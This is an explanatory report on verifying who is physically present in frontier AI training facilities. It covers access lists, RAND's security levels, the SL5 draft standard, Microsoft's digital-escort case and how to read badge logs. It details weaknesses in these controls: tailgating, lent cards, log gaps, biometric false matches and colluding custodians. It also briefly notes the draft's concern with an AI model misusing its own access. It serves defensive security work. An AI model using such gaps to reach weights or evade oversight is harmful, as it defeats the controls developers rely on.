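# Verifying who is physically present in frontier AI training facilities

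## What has to be verified: the rooms, the people and the claim

A frontier training facility is a data center in which a company trains the most capable AI models of its time, together with the offices and control rooms from which people can reach its systems. The main thing to protect there is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Much of the protection is software, but the chips, disks and cables are in a building that people enter and leave at all hours. Verifying physical presence means establishing which people were in which rooms, and when, well enough to satisfy someone who has reason to check.

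The developer trains the model, and the operator runs the building and controls entry to it. These are often two different companies.

### The rooms

Data centers differ a great deal in size, but the list of rooms is fairly stable. ISO/IEC (2018), part of a series from the international standards bodies, includes entrances, loading bays, offices and plant rooms, and ISO/IEC (2021) defines most of the technical spaces. In plainer words, and with the people who usually have work there:

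| Place | What is in it | Who has ordinary business there |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Fence, gate, outdoor cameras | Guards, drivers, everyone on the way in |
| Loading dock and holding rooms | Deliveries; equipment waiting to go into service or just taken out | Drivers, hardware vendors, technicians |
| Data hall | Racks of AI chips, servers and disks | Technicians, hardware vendors |
| Network rooms | Cables entering the building, switching equipment | Network engineers, telecoms companies |
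| Power and cooling rooms | Switchboards, batteries, chillers | Electricians, maintenance contractors |
| Management room | Consoles for running the building and the machines | The operator's engineers |
| Security control room | Camera screens, door alarms, the access system | Guards |
| Offices with access to weights | Workstations that reach the training systems | The developer's researchers, cleaners |

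Some of these places are easy to overlook. A holding room may contain a disk removed from a rack that morning. Under the ISO/IEC definition, outside service providers may enter network rooms, with restrictions. Offices in another city can also count, because someone working there may have access to the model weights. In *Security*, a conference talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) mentioned that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected developers to move them back to the data centers.

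*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data center's computer system by function into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management. Administrators use the machines in the management zone to configure and monitor everything else, and they may do so from a desk far from the racks. A list of rooms to watch therefore has to include both the rooms that hold these machines and the rooms where administrators work. The draft offers little guidance on controlling physical entry, because it leaves the perimeter, the building and the staff to a separate effort.

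A verifier also shouldn't assume that everything on the plan works. The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade body, reports that some perimeter systems were not operational when data centers went live, so owners relied on temporary measures. It also describes cameras mounted 18 feet up, though somebody expected to use them for facial recognition. A site's early records may therefore be sparse even if nobody is hiding anything.

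### The people

The developer's own researchers may have the deepest access to the model, but they mostly work through a network and may have the least need to be near the chips. The people nearest the chips are the operator's technicians, who replace parts, and hardware vendors' engineers, who come in for faults the technicians can't fix. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the densest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Software can route around many of those failures for a while, but eventually someone has to go in and replace the hardware, so a working site could not keep everyone out of the data hall for long.

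Guards can move freely through the building and also staff the room that receives the camera feeds and door alarms. Cleaners go nearly everywhere, often at quiet hours. Many builders and electricians are on site whenever the owner is extending it. Visitors include prospective customers, inspectors, auditors and executives. Several of these groups work for subcontractors, so the operator may know the firm better than it knows the person who turns up.

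### What someone inside could do

Someone inside the facility could steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that nobody can memorise or recite that much. They have to leave over a network or on a device, which makes them easier to guard than most secrets. Algorithmic secrets are harder to guard because they can be much smaller. Thiergart notes that they may amount to a couple of lines of code, which a person can memorise.

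Someone inside the facility could attach or alter a piece of hardware that keeps working after she leaves. This need not take long or cost much. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) mentions a $180 USB cable that can give full remote control of a device. She could also sabotage the facility, either crudely by disrupting power or cooling, or quietly by corrupting a training run. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) pays particular attention to checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that a developer saves so that training can restart after a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Finally, she could measure the electromagnetic and power signals that electronic equipment gives off, from which an attacker with the right instruments may infer secrets such as encryption keys.

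Which rooms matter depends on which of these threats the verifier is worried about. If the only concern is theft, the verifier can concentrate on the places from which someone could reach the weights, but a verifier who is also worried about sabotage has to cover the chiller room as well.

### RAND's five security levels

How much checking is enough depends on who might be trying to get in. The usual vocabulary for this comes from a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organization, which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level should withstand. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to get at model weights, and estimated how feasible each one was for five grades of attacker. They generally assigned a protective measure to the lowest level at which the attack it counters becomes feasible. Each level also includes the measures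 from all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | What RAND asks for on people and premises |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | What a cloud provider's data center already has |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Guards; entry for authorised people only; visitors restricted and logged |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Guarded or locked at all times; frequent sweeps for intruders; tests of physical security |
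| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | More guarding; meticulous logging of all access; no devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | More guarding again; supervised access for everyone; rigorous device inspections |

The threat model covers insiders only from SL3. At SL2, guards are meant to keep strangers out, and a technician with a valid card is outside the threat model, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. When a company reports SL2 protection, a verifier therefore learns little about the conduct of the people it lets in.

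RAND presents the levels as rough benchmarks, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The report covers only the theft of model weights, so it offers little guidance on protecting other targets, such as the chillers.

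Where developers stand on the scale is mostly private. Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies can now build SL5 facilities with proven technology. Its argument is about facilities for inference, which means running finished models, with fixed software and restricted physical access. Those restrictions probably would not carry over unaltered to a training site, where researchers keep changing the code and hardware keeps breaking.

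The most detailed current proposal for what SL5 would require of a building is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft released as version 0.1 in March 2026. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads and that draws on engineers from the frontier labs, data center companies and government. The draft starts from NIST's general catalogue of security controls and from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive classified material. Any system with network access to the protected models has to be inside a "Red Zone", a continuous hardened enclosure of walls, floor and ceiling. Every entrance and exit has an access control vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops one person from slipping in behind another. Only staff at the highest of five vetting levels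 may enter without an escort. Remote offices on the protected network have to meet the same requirements.

The draft is preliminary and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction. But it goes further than RAND's benchmark because it aims to protect models from sabotage as well as theft. There is little to compare it with. The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed the security standards in common use and concluded that none of the most widely applied ones was designed with frontier training in mind.

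### Five claims about one night shift

Suppose that a technician works the night shift at such a site. At 02:10 a disk in the data hall drops off the network, and in the morning it is missing from its rack. Someone asks who was in the hall. The answer could be any of five claims:

1. She had authorisation to enter the data hall that night.
2. The reader at the door registered her credential, the card, phone, code or fingerprint that a person presents to get in.
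3. She herself went through the door.
4. She was in the hall at 02:10.
5. Nobody else was.

People switch between these claims without noticing. Someone who says "We know who was in there, we have the badge logs" starts from claim 2 and concludes something close to claim 5.

The first depends only on a list and would be true even if she had spent the night at home. The second concerns only her card, which a colleague could have been carrying. For the third, a verifier needs something that links the card to her, such as a fingerprint, a guard who looked at her face, or a camera with a usable view. The fourth also involves time, so if she went in at 01:50, the verifier still has to rule out that she had left by 02:05. This is difficult because many doors don't record exits.

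Later claims in the list are harder to support, but they do not always imply the earlier ones. If she tailgated, following a colleague in after he used his card, claims 3 and 4 are true and claim 2 is false. Claim 5, read strictly, would be true even if no one were in the hall.

Claim 5 is also the most important, because without it the first four establish only that she could have taken the disk. If she is innocent, she remains a suspect with no way to clear herself.

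Claim 5 is the hardest to verify because it is negative. No single picture can prove it, whereas one clear, reliably timed picture of her face at 02:10 is enough for claim 4, however bad the other records are. For claim 5, the verifier needs to know every way into the hall, including unintended ones, and have a record of each, without gaps, that would have shown anyone coming through. The hall must also have been empty to begin with, because someone who went in on the previous shift and stayed would not appear in that night's records. RAND's sweeps for intruders help most with this last problem. If guards searched the hall at 01:00 and found nobody, the verifier has to account for only the next seventy minutes instead of the room's whole history.

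A clean record can be weak evidence that nobody extra was in the hall. Suppose an extra person is there on one night in a thousand, and the records miss such a person half the time. After a night with nothing unusual in the records, the chance that someone was there falls from 0.1 percent to about 0.05 percent. It is low mainly because such visits were assumed to be rare in the first place. Over a year of such nights, the chance of at least one unrecorded visitor is about one in six. Real intruders will escape the records more often than this, because they will not choose their nights at random.

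Stricter rules change the wording of claim 5 but do not remove the difficulty. Under two-person integrity, which the SL5 draft requires in Red Zones, she could not be in the hall alone, so the claim becomes "she and one named colleague, and nobody else". Even if claim 5 is proven, it covers only who was physically in the room, and someone else may have been using the same machines remotely.

### Who is checking

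A verifier is anyone who checks a claim of this kind. How far down the list they can check depends a good deal on their position.

The operator has the most information, including the access list, badge records and camera footage. It also has the guards and can send someone to look behind the racks, so it is the party most likely to be able to support claim 5. Its weakness as a verifier is that its own staff keep the records about their colleagues and themselves. The SL5 draft has the same weakness because it lets the company's chief security officer or site security manager certify the facility. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

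A customer, typically a developer renting space, sees part of this. ISO/IEC distinguishes co-location, where customers bring their own equipment and the operator supplies the building, power and cooling, from co-hosting, where the operator also provides the equipment. Both have a demarcation point, where control passes from one party to the other. The developer can usually see its own systems and the names it has put forward for access. It also gets the operator's badge records and footage if the contract says so. Even then, the records may be split across systems. The Security Industry Association describes shared sites with "reader farms" at the doors because the different access systems cannot work together. A developer that owns its building avoids these problems but has no second party watching who enters.

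An outsider, such as a regulator, an insurer or another state, normally sees a certificate or an auditor's report, and perhaps what a guide shows it on an arranged visit. This evidence mainly concerns whether the operator has sensible procedures, and it does not establish even claim 1 for a particular technician on a particular night. Outsiders may not even learn that a security incident has happened. IAPS notes that most AI companies had no duty to report such incidents when it wrote, and that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government.

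## Deciding who may enter, and what being inside allows

The first of the five claims about the night-shift technician is the easiest to check, by looking her up on the access list, which records who may enter which room and when. A verifier also uses the list to interpret the other evidence. For example, a badge record, the log entry that a door reader makes when someone presents a card, may show that her card opened the data hall at 01:50. The verifier can then check the list to see whether she was allowed to be there at that time.

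### Building and keeping the list

A careful operator approves people room by room. A manager requests access to a particular room for a named person and gives a reason. Someone else, who is responsible for that room, approves or refuses. The security office then enters the permission, with its hours and an expiry date. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a set of basic measures for organisations that build AI systems, applies the principle of least privilege to sensitive data, giving people only the access their work requires. The same principle also works for rooms. An engineer who services the chillers needs access to the cooling room, and she can request access to the data hall on the day she has to fix something there.

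Expiry dates matter most for contractors. When an employee leaves, payroll has to know, and a well-run company tells the security office the same day. But a contractor's electrician can stop coming without anyone telling the security office, and without an expiry date, his access card may keep working until somebody notices.

Outdated access is harder to spot when people change jobs than when they leave. Access systems usually bundle doors into groups such as "data hall, nights". Someone who changes jobs gets the new group at once because they need it to work, but their old access can go unnoticed because nobody complains that a door still opens. Operators therefore review access every few months, with the person responsible for each room confirming or removing every name on its list. The work is tedious, and a busy manager with four hundred names to check may approve them all, which is one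 reason auditors later test a sample.

A verifier should also ask for two much shorter lists, one of the people whose cards open every door, usually guards and building managers, and one of the people who can edit the access list. Someone who can edit the access list could add a name on Friday and delete it on Monday, and a verifier who saw only Tuesday's list would miss the change. The verifier therefore needs the history of changes as well as the current version.

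Visitors usually get a card for the day after reception has checked their identity and a member of staff has agreed to host them. The access system may list that card only as "Visitor 14". Reception's record is then the only link between the card and a person, and if the operator deletes it before the door records, it can no longer tell who used the card.

The list of people allowed in does not apply during an emergency. When a fire alarm sounds, doors on escape routes normally unlock so that people can get out, and firefighters and paramedics go where they have to. A good operator sends a guard with them, takes down their names afterwards and searches the hall before locking it again. From the alarm until the guards finish that search, the verifier has a gap in the evidence that nobody else was in the hall.

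### How a list goes stale

Suppose that on 1 October the operator of a small data hall compares the cards that open it with the current staff and contractor rosters.

| Card holder | What the rosters show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Osei, technician | Employed; works in the hall | Keep |
| Lind, technician | Moved to purchasing in May | Remove |
| Reyes, cooling contractor | Left his firm on 20 June | Remove; look for any use since |
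| Hahn, chip vendor's engineer | Still with the vendor; her job here ended in August | Remove |
| "Contractor 7" | No firm can say who has this card | Disable it and find it |
| Sato, network engineer | On leave until January | Suspend |
| Novak, guard, old card | Reported lost in May | Cancel |
| Novak, guard, new card | Employed; patrols the hall | Keep |
| (no card) Brandt, technician | Joined in September; works in the hall | Ask how he gets in |

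Eight cards open the hall, but only two should. Checking only whether each holder still has a job would have found Reyes and "Contractor 7" but missed the other four problems. Finding those requires rosters that list what people do and where, which contractors' rosters often don't.

The operator found Brandt only because it also ran the comparison in the other direction, from the rosters to the cards. He has worked for a month in a room he cannot open. His colleagues most likely let him in, so the badge records for that month don't show him, even though he was there every day.

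Reyes's case shows why an operator should review its access list at intervals shorter than the time it keeps its records. RAND's baseline includes camera footage and access logs with 90-day retention. If the operator keeps its records for exactly that long, the oldest ones on 1 October are from 3 July, and nobody can tell whether someone used his card in the first thirteen days after he left.

A verifier can also estimate how many leavers' cards are likely to be active. If a site has 400 people on its list and 30 percent leave each year, it has 120 leavers a year. If their cards stay active for ten days on average, about three cards (120 × 10 ÷ 365) will still work on any given day. If the operator removes leavers only at a quarterly review, the average delay is about 45 days and about 15 cards will still work. An operator that reports no active leavers' cards either cancels them unusually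 quickly or hasn't checked.

### Who may enter under the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has much stricter rules than most operators use. Under the draft, the organisation gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the model weights. The organisation reviews each position's level every year and whenever the position's duties change significantly.

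People at all five levels fill in a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. The company also interviews people at the top two levels and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Staff at SenL-3 and above must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 they must also give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 some restrictions continue after they leave the company.

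In the hardened Red Zones, everyone below SenL-5, including SenL-4 staff and vendors' engineers, must have a SenL-5 escort at all times, and their actions must be logged. Two authorised people must also be present at all times. Taken literally, these rules mean that a visiting engineer, who is not authorised, needs two authorised people present to replace one faulty part. In a data hall where hardware fails every day, this would take a lot of staff time.

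The draft gives no staffing figures, but covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Two posts therefore need at least nine custodians, not counting cover for illness and holidays. All nine hold the highest clearance on the site, so the rule increases the number of trusted people, even though it is intended to limit what any one of them can do.

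### What a second person adds

Under two-person integrity, someone who wants to remove a disk has to do it in front of a colleague, recruit the colleague, or wait until the colleague isn't looking. The rule also protects the innocent, because if the night-shift technician had a partner with her at 02:10, she has a witness. But it works only if the partner is awake, in the room, and able to understand what he is watching.

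If the two people collude, the rule fails. The records may then be worse than useless, because they show full compliance and each person vouches for the other.

The rule gives more protection the more independent the two people are. Suppose one custodian in 200 would steal for an outsider. If partners were fully independent, both would be willing in one pair out of 40,000. But colleagues are not independent, because one may recruit the other or the same government may have approached both. If a corrupt custodian's partner is also corrupt one time in ten, the figure becomes one pair in 2,000. That is a tenth of the risk with a single custodian, but 20 times the risk with fully independent partners.

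The draft pairs this rule with dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a sensitive command, and it repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating that duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotating the people who share a room also helps, but only partly. If two of twelve custodians are working together and the site draws one pair at random each night, the two will share a shift on one night in 66 on average, or five or six nights a year. One night may be enough, but they can't choose when they are paired, and they spend all their other shifts beside someone who might notice something. NIST also advises organisations to weigh the danger of waiting for a second approval when public safety requires an immediate response. An operator has the same problem if a battery room catches fire while only one custodian is nearby.

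All of this assumes that the company can find people it has good reason to trust. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that it can do so alone, and they list the sufficiency of private vetting at this level as an open question. A company can use only sources it can lawfully access, and a state that places an agent will presumably have prepared for those. The draft suggests that a government might help through contracts for classified work, information sharing, or new legal powers. It also leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens, and whether the laws of California and Illinois allow companies to monitor staff as closely as the draft proposes.

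RAND researchers reached a similar view about algorithmic secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes government-standard vetting among the measures for its top two security levels, and concludes that some of those measures may not be achievable without government help. Thorough vetting also creates sensitive records that could be stolen. In the mid-2010s, an attack that investigators attributed to Chinese state hackers exposed the personal information of more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for US security clearances. A developer that collects similar forms from all its staff will hold a smaller set of such records, including details of debts and foreign relatives that a foreign intelligence service could use to recruit them.

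### Shared buildings

In colocation, where several companies rent space in one building, the operator issues the access cards and keeps the door records. It also decides which of its own guards, cleaners and technicians may enter, so the developer may have approved only some of the people with access to its hall.

Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn that American and Chinese companies already lease space in the same buildings, where an attacker could walk in and plant a device or alter hardware. They say colocation facilities account for more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers but only about a fifth of its computing capacity. A developer that leases a whole building doesn't share it with rivals, but the landlord still holds the door records.

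The operator often provides only an extract of its entry records. Suppose the developer asks for September's entries to its hall and receives 312 lines, all for its own twenty people. If the operator's staff filtered the records by employer, the extract omits every cleaner, guard and technician who used the same door, and the developer can't tell from it how many there were. The operator may have an honest reason for filtering, such as the privacy of other customers' staff, but the contract should require extracts to cover every entry through the developer's doors, whoever made it. The developer also needs to know who else could enter, since a card that nobody used in September may still work.

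### Presence without access, and access without presence

Physical presence is often a poor sign of access to a model, because people in the data hall often can't reach it and people outside often can. Yet verifiers care about presence largely because they treat it as a sign of access.

An administrator at home may be able to copy files or start or stop a training run, depending on her permissions. Servers also commonly contain a management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection. An administrator can use it to restart the server, watch its screen and replace its basic software, even when the main processor is off. These controllers are meant to save trips to the rack, and someone who controls one can do much of what a person at the rack can do, even from another country.

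The SL5 draft tries to tie access to physical presence again. Its protected network has no connection to outside networks, so anyone who reaches the models over it must be in a Red Zone, though that zone may be an office in San Francisco when the chips are in Texas. Even a perfect record of who entered the data hall would omit someone working in that office. Door records also would not show an AI model misusing its own access. The draft treats such a model as a distinct kind of insider threat but leaves specific countermeasures to later versions.

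A person standing next to the chips may have no useful access. If the racks are locked, a cleaner can't touch the equipment. If the weights on a disk are encrypted and the key is elsewhere, someone who takes the disk can't read them. Under the SL5 draft, even a custodian in the room could not simply type in a program to copy the weights, because the machines that hold them run only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature.

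However, encryption offers limited protection because the chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Under the draft, decryption should happen only inside the AI chip, with protection against physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues report that current commercial chips do not meet this standard, and that their makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. So a skilled person with time alone at an open rack is still a serious concern.

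Another measure in the draft may make controlling the doors more important. The draft caps how much data can leave the innermost systems by cable, so that an intruder on the network can't send out a whole model. Somebody must therefore carry legitimate transfers above the cap out of the building on encrypted disks.

Presence is a fairly good guide to who could have tampered with hardware or damaged the cooling, but a poor guide to who could have copied the weights, because someone with the right account permissions could do that from another city. To investigate theft, a verifier has to compare the door records with the list of accounts and permissions.

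### Microsoft's digital escorts

Escorts can also accompany people who work over a network. In July 2025 ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain computer systems for the US Defense Department. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft's workforce was global, and hiring enough Americans would have been expensive, so it used "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances who acted as intermediaries between the foreign engineers and the machines.

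An engineer in China filed a request to work on a problem, and an escort in the United States picked it up. They met on a video call, where the engineer sent commands and the escort pasted them into the government's system. The system's data was below the "classified" level but included material that directly supported military operations. One contractor's team of about fifty escorts handled hundreds of these sessions a month with engineers and developers in China.

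Many of the escorts could not judge whether the commands were safe. One job advertisement offered pay starting at $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed technical skills only as desirable. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica anonymously. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, agreed that an escort would have no idea if a harmless-looking script did something malicious. He said that an escort allowed for "a recording and a witness". NIST's guidance for maintenance at restricted sites had already called for escorts who were technically qualified as well as cleared.

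Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it trained the escorts and reviewed requests internally. A former vice president who had helped develop the scheme pointed to audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. ProPublica's evidence that the supervision was weak is much stronger than its evidence of any damage. It did not show that any engineer had attacked the government's systems, and said that it was difficult to know whether one had.

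Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days. The Defense Department opened an investigation and ordered an outside audit. ProPublica then obtained the security plan Microsoft had given the department and reported that it described "escorted access" without mentioning foreign engineers. ProPublica also reported that Microsoft confirmed having used a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud.

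In September 2025 the department changed its rules. According to ProPublica, escorts must now be technically qualified in the system they give access to, and logs must record the identities of the escort and the person escorted, that person's country of origin, and the commands executed. A law followed in December. ProPublica describes it as a ban on direct or indirect access for people in China and other adversary countries, whereas GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, a contractors' guide to the bill, describes a ban on citizens of such countries. A company would need different records to prove a person's location than to prove their citizenship. As of 2026 the department would not say whether its investigation had found anything.

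Representative Elise Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025) proposed a broad definition of "indirect access" that included receiving or deriving information about a system's configuration, network architecture or access logs. An engineer who only hears a detailed account of what has gone wrong with a server would come close to meeting that definition, and the engineers in China heard such accounts every day.

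Even accurate door records could have missed this arrangement, because neither the engineer nor the escort had to enter the data center. The case is also relevant to escorts who accompany visitors in person. The SL5 draft's escort rule specifies the escort's clearance and a log, but it does not require the escort to understand the work. A custodian who watches a vendor's engineer replace a circuit board, but can't tell one board from another, is in much the same position as the escort on $18 an hour.

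### Room by room

The table lists what a person could do in each room of a training site, given time and no competent escort. The last column shows how far someone could do the same from outside.

| Place | What presence there allows | Could someone do it from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Watching deliveries and shift changes | Mostly, from a public road |
| Loading dock and holding rooms | Taking a disk that awaits destruction; altering new equipment before installation | Only earlier in the supply chain |
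| Data hall | Removing disks, attaching devices, disconnecting machines, measuring stray signals; reading weights only where encryption or chip protection fails | Copying weights and stopping machines, yes, with the right account; attaching devices, no |
| Network rooms | Cutting connections; intercepting traffic, which encryption makes much less useful | Often, by changing the settings of network equipment |
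| Power and cooling rooms | Shutting down or damaging the site; normally no view of the weights | Shutting down, yes, if the controls accept remote commands |
| Management room | Whatever the consoles and the logged-in accounts permit | Yes, wherever the operator allows remote administration |
| Security control room | Watching the cameras, opening doors, perhaps editing the access list | Yes, if the access system is reachable over a network |
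| Offices with access to weights | Using an unlocked workstation; overhearing talk and reading screens, two of the leaks that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe | Using the account, yes, where staff may work remotely; overhearing, only with a device or an informant |

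## Reading badge and door records

After an incident, most investigators first ask for the door-control system's log. It can show that a reader registered a technician's credential at a particular door and time. How much it helps with harder questions, such as whether she went in herself and who was with her, depends on how the door works.

### One entry, step by step

The technician holds her card to the reader beside the data hall door and types a PIN. Older cards send only a fixed number, while newer ones also answer a cryptographic challenge that only a chip with the right key can answer. The reader passes the result to the door controller, a small computer that often serves several doors. The controller checks its own copy of the access list to see whether the card may open this door at this hour. If so, it releases the lock for a few seconds.

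A sensor on the door frame registers when the door opens and closes. The controller records each event and sends it to a central server, which stores the log and passes alarms to the guards. *Data Center Access Control* (2026), a guide from the security vendor Ambient.ai, describes two alarms that depend on this sensor. The "door forced open" alarm goes off when a door opens without a credential read, and the "door held open" alarm goes off when a door stays open beyond a set time, often because someone has propped it open.

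Leaving usually doesn't require a badge. At many doors, a person presses a button or walks up to a motion sensor, and the controller treats this as a request to exit. The log then shows that the door opened from the inside, with no card number. The log records which card went out only if the door has a second reader on the inside.

Door controllers keep their own copy of the access list so that the doors still work when the network fails. During a failure, a card that the security office has just cancelled may still open the door until the controller receives the new list. To explain a disputed entry, a verifier may therefore need the list that the controller held at the time, as well as the one on the server.

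### The fields of a record

The Ambient.ai guide recommends logging who, where, when and whether the system granted access, for every attempt. A fuller record of the technician's entry might contain these fields:

| Field | Example | What a verifier should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Event time | 01:50:07 | Whose clock is this, the controller's or the server's? |
| Time received | 01:50:08 | If the server received it much later, was the controller cut off? |
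| Door and reader | Hall A, outside | Is there a reader on the inside too? |
| Card number | 4417 | Who held this card on that date? |
| Name | The technician's | Does the name come from that night or from today's list? |
| Method | Card and PIN | Does this door accept anything weaker? |
| Result | Access granted | Does this mean that the lock released, or that the door opened? |

The name on a badge report may belong to someone who didn't have the card at the time. Some systems store only the card number and add the name when someone prints a report. If the operator has since given card 4417 to a new employee, the report may show that person entering the hall before he joined the company. The card's issue history shows who held it on that date, if the operator has kept it.

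The result field also varies between systems. Some record an entry as soon as the lock releases, while others wait until the door sensor detects the door opening. Two sites with identical traffic can therefore report different numbers of entries.

### A night's log, line by line

Suppose that Hall A has one door, with a reader on the outside and an exit button on the inside. The disk dropped off the network at 02:10. The door's log for that part of the night looks like this:

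| Line | Time | Card | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:50:07 | 4417 | Access granted |
| 2 | 01:50:10 | | Door opened |
| 3 | 01:50:21 | | Door closed |
| 4 | 01:57:32 | 2093 | Access denied: no permission for this door |
| 5 | 01:57:49 | | Request to exit; door opened |
| 6 | 01:57:56 | | Door closed |
| 7 | 02:04:40 | 3120 | Access granted |
| 8 | 02:04:50 | | Door not opened; lock engaged again |
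| 9 | 02:21:15 | | Request to exit; door opened |
| 10 | 02:22:00 | | Alarm: door held open |
| 11 | 02:22:34 | | Door closed |
| 12 | 02:48:09 | | Alarm: door forced open |
| 13 | 02:48:16 | | Door closed |
| 14 | 03:05:00 | | Controller offline |
| 15 | 03:19:00 | | Controller restarted |

Lines 1 to 3 show that someone used the technician's card and PIN, and that the door then stood open for eleven seconds. Two or three people could have walked through in that time, and the log would look the same if they had.

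Lines 4 to 6 are harder to interpret. The controller refused card 2093, and seventeen seconds later somebody inside pressed the exit button. That person may have let the colleague outside in, opened the door to turn him away, or left the hall. If only one person was inside before then, the hall now holds two people, one or none. If it holds one, that could be either of them, because the colleague may have gone in as the other person came out.

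In lines 7 and 8, the controller accepted card 3120, but nobody opened the door. A report that lists only "access granted" would place the cardholder in the hall when the disk disappeared from the network, but he probably stayed in the corridor. He is still worth interviewing because he was at the door less than six minutes before the disk disappeared.

The log has no entry for 02:10. The next entry is at 02:21, when someone opened the door from the inside and it stayed open for 79 seconds. That may have been a technician struggling with a trolley, but people could have gone through in either direction, and a door log does not record what they carried. Someone may have taken the disk out then or at any other time before morning, so the later entries matter too.

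A guard who opens the door with a mechanical key can set off the same alarm as someone who forces it, because the controller has registered neither a card nor a request to exit. To help explain the alarm in line 12, the verifier should ask for the register of who had keys that night. On a door without a sensor, opening it with the same key would leave no line in the log.

Lines 14 and 15 mark a fourteen-minute gap in which the controller itself stopped, so it recorded nothing. If only its link to the server had failed, it could have kept storing events and sent them later. Anyone with one of the keys could still get in during the gap. Whether other people could depends partly on the lock, because some locks release when they lose power and others stay locked from the outside.

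### One, two and three factors

How closely a door record ties a card to its holder depends on what the door required for entry. Security engineers distinguish three kinds of factor: something a person has, such as a card; something they know, such as a PIN; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Two cards count as only one factor, because someone who takes the holder's bag could get both.

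NIST's *FIPS PUB 201-3*, the US standard for the Personal Identity Verification (PIV) cards of federal employees and contractors, defines authentication as the process of establishing confidence in the identity of the cardholder presenting the card. That confidence can be higher or lower, and deciding which doors the cardholder may open is a separate step. NIST's *Guidelines for the Use of PIV Credentials in Facility Access* (SP 800-116) tell agencies how to choose among the card's authentication methods according to risk.

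A common scheme sorts areas into three tiers. *Data Center Access Control* recommends one authentication factor for "controlled" areas, such as the general building area, two for "limited" areas and three for "exclusion" areas, where an attendant should also watch the biometric check. The guide classes data halls as "limited", but a hall that holds frontier model weights seems to belong in the "exclusion" tier.

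If a door requires only a card, the log shows at most that somebody presented that card. A reader that checks only a fixed number can't distinguish the original card from anything else that sends the same number. NIST removed a method of this kind from its technical specifications in a 2024 revision, along with one that relied on someone looking at the card. Biometric Update's *NIST updates federal PIV standards to better align with FIPS 201* calls the first method outdated. A cryptographic challenge gives better evidence that the genuine card was at the reader, but a colleague may still have been carrying it.

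A PIN makes a lost or stolen card much less useful, but it does little about a lent card, since the owner can lend the PIN too. The 01:50 log entry therefore shows only that someone used the technician's card and PIN. That person was probably the technician, unless she lent both to make it look as if she was there.

A fingerprint or another biometric feature is much harder to lend than a badge. But biometric readers measure similarity and accept any match above a threshold the operator sets. Suppose a reader wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. If it first reads a card and compares the finger only with that cardholder's stored print, a stranger with a stolen card has a one in 100,000 chance of getting through. If it works without a card and searches the prints of all 400 people on the list, the chance rises to about one in 250. The entry would then be logged under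 the name of the matched employee, who may have been elsewhere.

A stricter threshold reduces this risk but turns away more authorized people. At a door with 600 entries a day, if 2 percent fail even after a second try, twelve people a day need another way in, such as a guard opening the door or a PIN. The evidence for those twelve entries is weaker, and the verifier can find them only if the log records the method used for each entry.

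A log entry backed by three authentication factors is good evidence that the technician was at the reader, but she could authenticate and then hold the door for somebody else. To link the check to the person who entered, an operator needs an attendant, or vestibules, sensors and cameras that can show how many people went through.

### Anti-passback

A door system can catch card sharing at the door without a camera. An employee goes in, passes her card back to someone outside, and he uses it to follow her. An anti-passback rule blocks this by refusing a card a second entry until it has been used to exit. The system must track whether each card is inside or outside, which requires a reader on both sides of the door.

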